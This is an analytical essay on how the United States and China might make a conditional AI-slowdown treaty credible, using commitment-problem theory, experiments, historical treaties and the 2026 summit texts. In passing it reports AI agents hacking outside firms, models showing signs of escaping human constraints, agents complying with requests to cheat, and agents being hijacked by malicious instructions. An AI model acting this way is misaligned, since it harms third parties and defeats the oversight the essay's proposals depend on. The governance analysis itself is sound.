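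Five years is ten times as long as the limits last in Norland and Sarda's invented treaty, and a leading state that expected to lose ground would probably resist it. The leading state could also wait out the term, because an extension needs agreement and any state that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition. The invented treaty has the same weakness over a shorter term, since an extension needs five of the panel's seven votes.

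Ending the limits could be dangerous, because developers might accumulate chips during the slowdown and then use them all for research on the day it ended. The AI Futures Project expects this could produce a very fast acceleration. Under Plan A, if the deal collapsed, the rivals would destroy the computing power added since it began. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each rival could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or the two could build them in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

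Finke's preference for raising the limit gradually is much easier to accept. On day 130 of the invented example, the panel could have allowed training runs 50 percent larger than before instead of lifting every limit. It could then have repeated the tests on the resulting models before deciding on the next increase.

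## Would states keep their promises when the trigger was reached?

The invented example assumed that Norland and Sarda would keep to their treaty. But no court or police force could make Norland hold back its best developer for 180 days. If Sarda expected Norland to break its promise, it would offer little in return.

### The commitment problem

War is costly for both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Another is the commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a deal, but at least one will have reason to break it, and no higher authority enforces it.

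Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot dead can't retaliate.

He also considers a state whose power is growing, which is closer to the AI case. Suppose Norland and Sarda dispute something worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning a conflict but would lose 20 units by fighting, so Sarda can expect a net gain of 30 if it fights now. Once Norland has automated its research, Sarda's chance of winning falls to 10 percent. Sarda would then expect a net loss of 10 from fighting, so it must accept whatever Norland offers. Norland could let Sarda have everything until then, but if that period accounts for only a tenth of the total value, Sarda gets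 10. Sarda does better by fighting now, even though a lasting even split would have given each state 50.

Sarda fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither state misjudges the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Sarda also has less drastic options, such as refusing to sign or starting a secret project as insurance.

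Powell (2006) traces Fearon's cases to a common mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A trigger tied to AI research automation would take effect when such a shift was most likely. Norland would have to keep its promise when it had the most to gain from breaking it, and Sarda would have little time to respond. By contrast, an oil-importing country that kept more than its share in 1979 would have gained some fuel but no lasting advantage over the others.

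Laboratory evidence supports the theory. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) finds that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict between players. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. Inspectors who tell Sarda exactly how far ahead Norland is would therefore help mainly if Norland loses something when they catch it cheating.

### How likely must detection be?

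Suppose Norland gains 50 units by keeping its promise. It gains 80 by cheating if nobody finds out, but only 20 if inspectors detect it, because Sarda then resumes its own training and other states retaliate. If the chance of detection is *p*, Norland gains 80 − 60*p* on average by cheating. That falls to 50 when *p* is one half, so Norland complies only if detection is at least that likely.

If faster research raises the payoff from undetected cheating to 110, the expected payoff from cheating becomes 110 − 90*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection. A state will then comply only if *p* is at least two thirds.

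The chance of detection also grows with time. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of catching a violation in any one quarter, they have a 51 percent chance of catching it within two quarters, 66 percent within three and 76 percent within four. Two quarters are enough to deter cheating for a prize of 80, but a prize of 110 requires four. Faster research therefore raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating and gives inspectors less time to reach it.

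Rewards and penalties can partly replace inspection. With the prize at 110, the required chance of detection falls back to one half if other states make compliance worth 15 more or detected cheating worth 30 less. But if Norland's lead becomes so large that even detected cheating is worth more than the 50 it gets from complying, no amount of inspection will make it comply, and it could break the promise openly.

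### Experiments with a shared threshold

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested whether groups would contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In the experiment, 500 students in Germany played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each chip that anyone contributed paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

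Players first announced non-binding pledges, then contributed. Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Another ten knew only the range it would come from, and a computer picked the number afterward.

| Threshold in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
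| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where the theory predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75. Above the break-even width of 15.8 chips, each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, although the group as a whole would gain from buying them.

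A warning can help if it is precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which groups of six contributed money toward a threshold over ten rounds. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90 percent of groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30 percent of groups contributed $120. When a surprise warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, the share was 70 percent, although with only ten groups per version, that improvement could have been due to chance. With a vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, the share was only 40 percent.

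Groups are less likely to reach a known threshold when it requires more of their money. In a follow-up with groups of five, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) found that every group reached a known threshold that required half of its money, but only 64 percent reached one that required three quarters. When the higher threshold was uncertain, 28 percent of groups contributed enough to reach its average value.

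### From groups of students to two rivals

Two states should find it easier than ten students to agree on who does what, and neither could hide in a larger group. But the break-even width in Barrett and Dannenberg's model does not depend on the number of players, so two states unsure where the danger began would each still be tempted to leave the sacrifice to the other.

A treaty trigger also differs from the thresholds in these games. Players who fell short lost money under the rules, but nothing bad has to happen on the day Norland's research becomes 50 percent automated. Negotiators can define the trigger precisely without knowing where the real danger begins. A precise trigger helps show who has broken the agreement, but it doesn't create the fear of a shared loss that led groups to cooperate.

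The games also left out rivalry, because no player could use withheld chips to dominate the others. Norland, however, might gain a lasting advantage by continuing its research. The experiments with shifting power are more relevant to that temptation, but their results are less encouraging. None of these experiments can show how often governments would break their promises, though they give good reason to expect that vague thresholds make promises weaker.

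### Small steps before the trigger

Norland and Sarda could start with small promises. Each might open one data center to inspectors, then a second, or delay one model by a week, and continue only if the other did the same. Neither would gain much by cheating at any one step. Fearon's analysis of territorial disputes supports this approach. In those disputes, the commitment problem leads to war only when even the smallest possible concession sharply changes the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands partly because it expected him to use the advantage to demand more.

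Experiments also offer modest support. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game in which an intermediate target made groups slightly more likely to reach the final one. In their follow-up, the pledges players made halfway through predicted how much their group eventually contributed, but their opening pledges did not. Governments could therefore renew their commitments every year, and again when a developer came close to the trigger.

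The step required at the trigger would be large, so years of punctual reports would reveal little about whether Norland would stop its largest training runs. Repeated dealings can even make agreement harder. In experiments by the political scientist Tingley, giving players more reason to care about the future led to more bargaining failures when their strength was shifting, presumably because the declining side had more to lose by waiting.

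A large early concession might work better. In another experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated wars over shifting power if the rising side made a large enough first offer. Norland could place some of its computing power under joint control before the trigger, but it would give up something valuable years before a pause that might never be needed.

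### Automatic activation in domestic law

Both legislatures could pass laws in 2027 that prohibit larger training runs as soon as the panel makes its determination. The limits would then take effect without a new decision by either government, and a developer that ignored them would face legal action in its own country's courts.

The United States has a mixed record with laws that have automatic triggers. A 2011 law required broad budget cuts if Congress failed to agree on savings. Congress did not agree, and the cuts took effect in March 2013, but Congress later eased them repeatedly. A 2024 law barred app stores from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business by January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended that order several times.

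A rival will also want to know whether the other country's courts can restrain its government. Chinese courts operate under the Communist Party's leadership, so a Chinese law would probably reassure Washington less than an American law would reassure Beijing. Automatic activation cannot stop a legislature from repealing its own law, but it is still worth having because a government that wanted to escape the limits would have to act publicly.

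### Trade pressure

Goldstein and Salib propose throttling trade to win China's agreement, but the same measure could also punish a party that broke an existing deal. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a successful precedent.

Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so a country that threatens them may not follow through. Recent American policy gives rivals reason to doubt that the United States would. Feng (2026) reported in *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* that neither tariffs nor export controls were working very well. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of trade disruption was reshaping American strategy, and that Washington had given China access to AI chips for little in return. In December 2026,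 Rhodium Group wrote that US technology controls could shift toward deal-making or strict enforcement, but that a middle path was more likely than either. A Chinese leader could reasonably expect a future president to give up the penalty as part of a deal.

If the United States is ahead, it would be more tempted to break the limits, and China would have to impose the penalty. China could restrict exports of rare earths, which many American manufacturers need. But a US government that expected automated research to transform its economy and military might accept the loss.

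### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals could disable the project with covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

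The threat addresses part of Fearon's problem. In his model, the declining state attacks early partly because it cannot commit to fighting later, when fighting will be a worse option. If Sarda were still able and willing to disable Norland's data centers in 2029, it would have less reason to attack in 2027, and Norland would gain less by breaking the limits.

But Sarda would have to detect the violation in time and be confident enough to attack. Norland could spread its research across many sites or use its better AI systems to defend them, so the threat might be weakest after the trigger. A false alarm could also start a war. States may keep the ability to sabotage one another under any treaty, and this gives the leading state some reason to comply. But making sabotage the treaty's normal penalty would be reckless, because a dispute over how to count research projects could then lead to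 an attack.

### AI agents that follow treaties

A more novel proposal, made in *Treaty-Following AI*, is to build the commitment into the AI systems themselves. An agent would follow its government's instructions unless they required it to violate a designated treaty. This would suit an agreement on AI research automation particularly well, because the agents doing the research would also have to carry out any prohibited work. If Norland ordered a training run above the limit, its agents would refuse to set it up.

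Obedient AI agents without such a restraint could make it easier for states to cheat. Human officials may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution under a later government, but AI agents would have less reason to do any of these. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

The proposal could also make promises to share the benefits of AI more credible. A follower might accept a slowdown in exchange for such a promise, then worry that the leader would break it once its lead had grown. If the leader's agents were bound to deliver the benefits, the promise might become nearly irrevocable.

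Treaty-following agents are not ready for this use, because attackers can hijack AI agents with malicious instructions and developers cannot yet make agents obey constraints reliably. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, leaving for later those of the private companies that lead frontier AI research. Sarda would have to verify that Norland used treaty-following agents for all its research and had not retrained a copy to ignore the treaty. Even if Sarda could verify this, the method would depend on controlling AI systems at the stage when the parties most doubted that they could.

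### Lawful withdrawal

Most arms control treaties let parties withdraw, so a party that wants to escape its duties may not need to cheat. In December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left the following June.

Norland could do the same as its largest developer approached the trigger. If it gave six months' notice in April 2029, it would be free in October, about when Sarda invoked the agreement. With the four months' notice that Finke recommends, it would be free in August.

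North Korea showed how a party can exploit a notice period. In 1993 it gave the three months' notice required to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day to go. When it revived the withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed it needed to wait only one more day.

An AI treaty could require a year's notice before withdrawal, make the period start again after any suspension, and keep the departing party bound by the limits until the year is over. Those terms might discourage states from joining, and a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably leave anyway. Even so, a long notice period would give Sarda time to prepare.

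### A change of government

The government in power when the trigger is reached may not be the one that signed the agreement. If the United States and China signed an agreement in 2027 and reached the trigger in 2029, an American president who took office in January 2029 would decide whether to comply. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, as the presidency changed hands.

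A new government might value the agreement less. If keeping the promise is worth 30 to it instead of 50, and the prize is the original 80, the chance of detection needed to make it comply rises from 50 to 83 percent. If keeping the promise is worth less than 20, even certain detection is not enough.

Approval by the legislature gives more politicians a stake in the agreement, but doesn't guarantee it will last. US presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty even though the Senate had approved both. China changes leaders less often, but a leader who faces little opposition can also reverse policy quickly.

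The treaty could require each new government to reaffirm it within 90 days of taking office. This would reveal a reluctant partner while there was still time to renegotiate, though it would not force anyone to comply. The experiments also suggest that a recent pledge predicts behavior better than an old one.

### When restraint is in the leader's own interest

The leader might keep its promise because it fears losing control of its own systems. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that countries can coordinate without outside enforcement when they have enough to gain by avoiding a catastrophic threshold.

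Suppose keeping its promise is worth 50 to Norland, undetected cheating is worth 110 if its research goes well, and a loss of control is worth −1,000. Even with no chance of being caught, Norland does better by keeping its promise if it thinks cheating carries more than about a 5 percent risk of losing control.

This works only if Norland's restraint reduces the risk. If Sarda would continue regardless, Norland could suffer from a disaster in Sarda's laboratories as well as its own. But if both governments fear losing control, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Fearon thinks a small number of states should be able to solve such a coordination problem by communicating. Inspectors would then mainly reassure two governments that already wanted to comply, which is much easier than catching one determined to cheat.

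Both governments must believe in the danger for the promises to hold. When Milinski and colleagues tested an earlier version of the threshold game in 2008, every group missed the target when doing so carried only a 10 percent chance of loss. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as governable, and in September 2026 neither Trump nor Xi showed much interest in a slowdown. Some developers have already held back over safety concerns, but Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is much shorter than the 180 days that Norland promised.

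Joint testing before the trigger is reached could make compliance more likely by giving both governments the same evidence. If the tests revealed a serious danger, Norland would have its own reason to stop. If they were inconclusive, as tests with present methods often are, Sarda would still have to rely on inspection and penalties.

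## Can non-binding statements lead to a binding agreement?

Unlike Norland and Sarda, which had a treaty, the United States and China have only statements, which impose no legal duty on either of them. Many treaties began as non-binding statements. A statement needs no vote in a legislature, and two governments can draft one in days, so it is an easy way to find out what a rival might accept.

A political statement can give both sides shared definitions, open a channel between their officials, get governments used to reporting to one another, and set a public standard that makes backing out embarrassing. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that states often prefer a soft commitment when they don't yet know how a rule would affect them, because they can learn from it and tighten it later. That experience may also lead states to decide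 they don't want the rule.

### How the nuclear powers stopped testing before the treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban in Geneva, though none of them had signed anything. A year later President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce it first. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, and exploded more than fifty devices before the end of the year. It must have been preparing for months while the pause still held.

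The second attempt went better. The Soviet Union announced a pause in nuclear testing in October 1991, and France and the United States followed in 1992. The US Congress put the American pause into law, allowing a limited number of tests after the first nine months and none after September 1996, unless another country tested after that date. In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a political commitment to finish a test-ban treaty no later than 1996. China was still testing, and France broke its pause that autumn for a last series of tests, but both had stopped by the time the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty text in September 1996.

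All four effects appear in this case, and the habit of reporting is perhaps the most instructive. Starting in 1976, a group of scientists met in Geneva to work out how countries could exchange seismic data that would reveal a nuclear test. They ran worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, before there was a treaty to verify, so negotiators knew roughly what a monitoring network could detect.

The statements may deserve less credit than this sequence suggests, since the end of the Cold War made both the pauses and the treaty easier. They also could not secure the ratifications the treaty still lacks. But they helped produce an agreed text and a working network, which is more than governments have for AI.

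### Thirty years of declarations on forests

Before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, the United States, Canada and several European governments wanted a treaty on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused to accept outside control over their land. The summit instead adopted the Forest Principles, whose title begins "Non-legally binding".

UN panels discussed a treaty for more than a decade afterward, and in 2007 the General Assembly adopted another non-binding text. In 2014, governments, companies and campaigners signed the New York Declaration on Forests, which aimed to halve the loss of natural forest by 2020 and end it by 2030. An assessment in 2019 found that losses had increased.

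The forest statements had shared wording, regular meetings, national reports and dates, but they lacked the consent of the states whose conduct a treaty would restrict. With nuclear testing, the governments that had to stop announced that they had done so, and anyone with a seismometer could check. A statement on AI is therefore more promising if it comes from the United States or China and commits that country to something the other can observe.

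### Five statements on AI before 2026

A conditional agreement needs at least a threshold, a duty and a deadline. Few of the main statements on AI contained more than one of these.

| Statement | Made by | Threshold | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | None | None beyond further talks | Another summit in 2024 |
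| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | Five red lines, one of them on self-improvement | None that binds a state | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union, without China | Left for later | Develop proposals for thresholds | Paris summit, February 2025 |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | None | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Immediate |
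| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | More than 200 public figures | Left to governments | None, but it asks governments for an agreement | End of 2026 |

The Bletchley Declaration, from a summit in Britain, mattered mainly because the United States and China both accepted that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety so that governments would share at least some evidence.

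The scientists in Beijing were much more specific. Their red line on self-improvement also covered AI that copies itself, or builds new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval. The other four lines covered seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out harmful cyberattacks, and deceiving the system's own makers. OpenAI's agents arguably crossed the cyberattack line in July 2026, depending on how much damage they did. No government had to respond, because none had accepted the line.

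At a September 2024 meeting in Venice, part of the same series, the scientists called for international agreements on emergency preparedness. States would register advanced models, disclose information about them and set up tripwires. Of all these statements, this one comes closest to a conditional agreement, though the scientists did not say where the tripwires should be or what would happen if a developer hit one.

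Some of the Beijing wording later reappeared elsewhere. Two months later, the ministers in Seoul listed AI that replicates and adapts "without explicit human approval or permission" among the severe risks, though they may not have taken the phrase from the scientists. In 2025, the organizers of the Global Call gave unauthorized self-replication and self-improvement as an example of a red line.

Commitments did not spread in the same way. The ministers in Seoul had planned to have threshold proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained none. China signed it, but the United States and Britain declined. In Seoul, sixteen companies had gone further than the governments by promising to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. Several have since done so, which is partly why the most detailed thresholds for AI research automation are in company policies.

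In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment specific enough for a state to break. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. But human control was already American policy, so the United States promised only to continue an existing practice, and neither side offered a way to verify compliance.

The Global Call asked for an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks remain, no such agreement exists, and nothing the United States and China published in 2026 contains a red line. The employee statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools rather than limits, a goal that governments could start on without agreeing where the red lines are.

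### What China and the United States wanted in September

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials supported such talks even without a treaty in view, arguing that they would give the US insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers took as a list of Chinese conditions. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, describes two of them. One was that negotiators separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The other was that the United States first show that any rules bind its own companies, for example through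 independent audits. The Chinese side had also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This would amount to a threshold with duties attached, if the two governments could agree on which capabilities to cover.

US officials wanted less and reportedly proposed asking American and Chinese laboratories to police themselves and share information that would help prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. On September 8 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress thinks his answer could change if China agreed to one, but his remark could equally mean that he had not asked China.

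The think tank proposed five results for the talks: an "AI red phone", a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing with a date for its next meeting, a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The summit produced the red phone and part of the working group proposal, since the two governments set a month for more talks but did not mention pacing.

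### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American and Chinese texts in full, and they are nearly identical. Both set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. But in the American text the dialogue is a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange will occur "by" November 2026, while in the Chinese text it is an "AI Dialogue" that will meet "in" November.

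The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in a dialogue but could be a serious defect in a treaty. A government that did not want to report an "SI incident" could argue that no superintelligent system was involved, which would exclude every AI incident of 2026.

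US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer played down the result, saying there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". A week after the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

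He had given his reason in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the simplest form of the leader's objection to a trigger. It doesn't rule out the incident channel, which restricts nobody.

China treated the dialogue as useful but secondary. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. A year earlier, the Trump administration had rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. So even if the two countries agreed on a duty, they might still disagree about whether to formalize it through the United Nations.

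### Qiushi and the guardrails of November

Official Chinese language on AI risk became much stronger in the weeks around the next summit. The Qiushi essay that raised the threat to human survival also warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit China to anything, but it sets a kind of public standard, because a Chinese negotiator would now find it awkward to dismiss the danger as an American invention.

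Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint" and reports that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. A minimum guardrail could be a rule that each country applies separately, while a joint one suggests a shared mechanism. No text has been published, so outsiders can't tell which they meant.

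The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not present this as an agreement between the two presidents.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in decisions that use military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But it is weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and because the agreement is missing from China's account, while the Lima wording appeared in both governments'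 accounts.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for (September) | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Limits on AI (November) | Guardrails needed, no details | Coordinate against safety risks, keep AI under human control |
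| Military AI (November) | Humans always involved in decisions | Not mentioned |

Neither side had changed its position on the technology. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

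### Has the dialogue met?

The United States and China held at least one meeting of their AI dialogue before formally establishing it. On September 24, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the talks took place in New York and that officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. This earlier meeting explains why both September texts refer to the "next" exchange.

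The November exchange is harder to confirm. On October 8 a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning told him to ask the department in charge, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported. On November 10 Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

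Five days after the summit, the Chinese business site Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, in a picture caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by December 5. The presidents kept the date if their own conversation counts as the dialogue, but there is no public sign that officials met to compare test methods.

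Two governments that can't show whether they held a meeting are far from being able to certify what happens inside a laboratory. A dialogue would be easy to check if it had a published agenda, named heads of delegation and a record of attendance. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### From a channel to a duty to notify

Neither September text obliges anyone to use the incident channel. In Bessent's version, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), either side "should be able to" send a prompt warning, but neither has to. The two countries have had trouble with voluntary channels before. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister, and Beijing refused.

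The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, with no rule about when to use it. They added a duty to report certain events in a 1971 agreement, which took effect the day they signed it. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. The agreement named the hotline as the main means of sending urgent messages.

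Non-binding guidelines on nuclear accidents led to a binding agreement much faster. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on which accidents countries should report to their neighbors. The Soviet Union did not follow them when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the world found out two days later because detectors at a Swedish power plant picked up the fallout. Governments adopted a binding convention on early notification that September, and it entered into force in October. The guidelines had already settled much of the drafting. Both the United States and China later joined the convention, so neither can object in principle to a duty of this kind.

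A first draft for AI might read:

> Each party shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning that, in its territory, (a) an AI system has left its authorized environment and entered someone else's computer system, or (b) a developer's own figures have passed the agreed level of AI research automation.

The channel needs part (b) to serve a conditional agreement, because a company could hand over all its experiments to AI agents without anything going wrong, and a channel reserved for accidents would not cover that.

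Part (a) avoids a weakness in the nuclear convention, which applies only if an accident might affect another country. The firms that OpenAI's agents were known to have hacked were not Chinese, so a rule modeled on the convention might not have required the United States to tell China anything. But the event still mattered to China because of what the agents had been able to do. A test based on the system's behavior would cover the event, and inspectors could agree more easily on whether the behavior had occurred than on whether the incident was "serious" or a "loss of control".

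*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, lists four questions the clause leaves open about the channel: which incidents the two sides must report, how soon, what information they must share, and what happens if one doesn't comply. It reports that the Chinese negotiators had too little time in September to settle specifics and left them for November. It also argues that without reporting there can be no record of cases to show how the risks develop, much as the seismologists learned from their trials.

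EconoTimes points out two more gaps: who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. The two sides could easily fill the first by each naming an office that answers at any hour and by sending a test message every month. For the second, they could start small, with a duty to answer written questions within three days.

Domestic law is a less obvious obstacle, because a government cannot pass on news of an incident within 24 hours if it has not yet heard about it. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the report goes to a state office, not the federal government. Chinese cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour, though they were not written for AI laboratories. Unless the United States shortened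 its deadlines, it would often be late even when acting in good faith, and Beijing would have no way to know that. A US state could shorten a reporting deadline even though it cannot conclude a treaty, and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could start building trust and institutions before the federal government does.

Sanctions for failing to report are the hardest part to negotiate. The parties might begin with a mild one. If either discovers an event that the other should have reported, it may demand a meeting within a week and make that demand public. This would give an honest government a reason to report early, because a late notice would look worse than a prompt one, but it would not deter a government determined to hide a breakthrough.

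Abiri would have the dialogue turn next to a different subject, the duties developers must meet before they release a system. These duties would apply from the start and might do more for safety in the short run, but they would not cover research automated with unreleased models. A duty to notify is therefore the better second step toward an agreement on research automation, and it requires much less of either government.

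### The case that statements replace action

A leader who announces a dialogue gets credit for dealing with the problem and faces less pressure to do more. Trump's conduct after the September summit fits this pattern. He could cite a channel for dialogue, and within days he had turned down further cooperation with China and settled for voluntary promises from companies. The forest declarations suggest that governments can continue this way for decades, with each new declaration making up for the failure of the last.

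"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?", a 1996 article by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states keep most of their international promises largely because they promise little beyond what they would have done anyway. The Lima statement is a good example of such a promise. If Washington and Beijing both keep it, that will be almost no evidence of whether either would give up part of a lead in AI.

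Vague agreement can also hide a disagreement, and "human control" is as open to different readings as "loss of control". Drafters who inherited the phrase would have a harder time than those who started without it, because each side could claim that the other had already accepted its reading.

The analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected little substantial cooperation soon, though some thought modest steps could lead to deeper ties. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI essential to global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. If she is right, the two states would have no treaty even if they had never made non-binding statements, and they would also have no channel for talks.

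The sceptics' case is strongest against statements that nobody can check. The statement on "human control" has no deadline and names no event that anyone could report as missed. The promise to finish a test ban by 1996 was also non-binding, but everyone could see in 1996 whether governments had kept it. The September texts are better than the November ones by this standard because they named a month, although nobody can confirm that the resulting meeting took place. In Miami, the two presidents could improve on both sets of texts, without reducing anyone's lead, by naming the offices that will answer the channel and one kind of event that each side must report.
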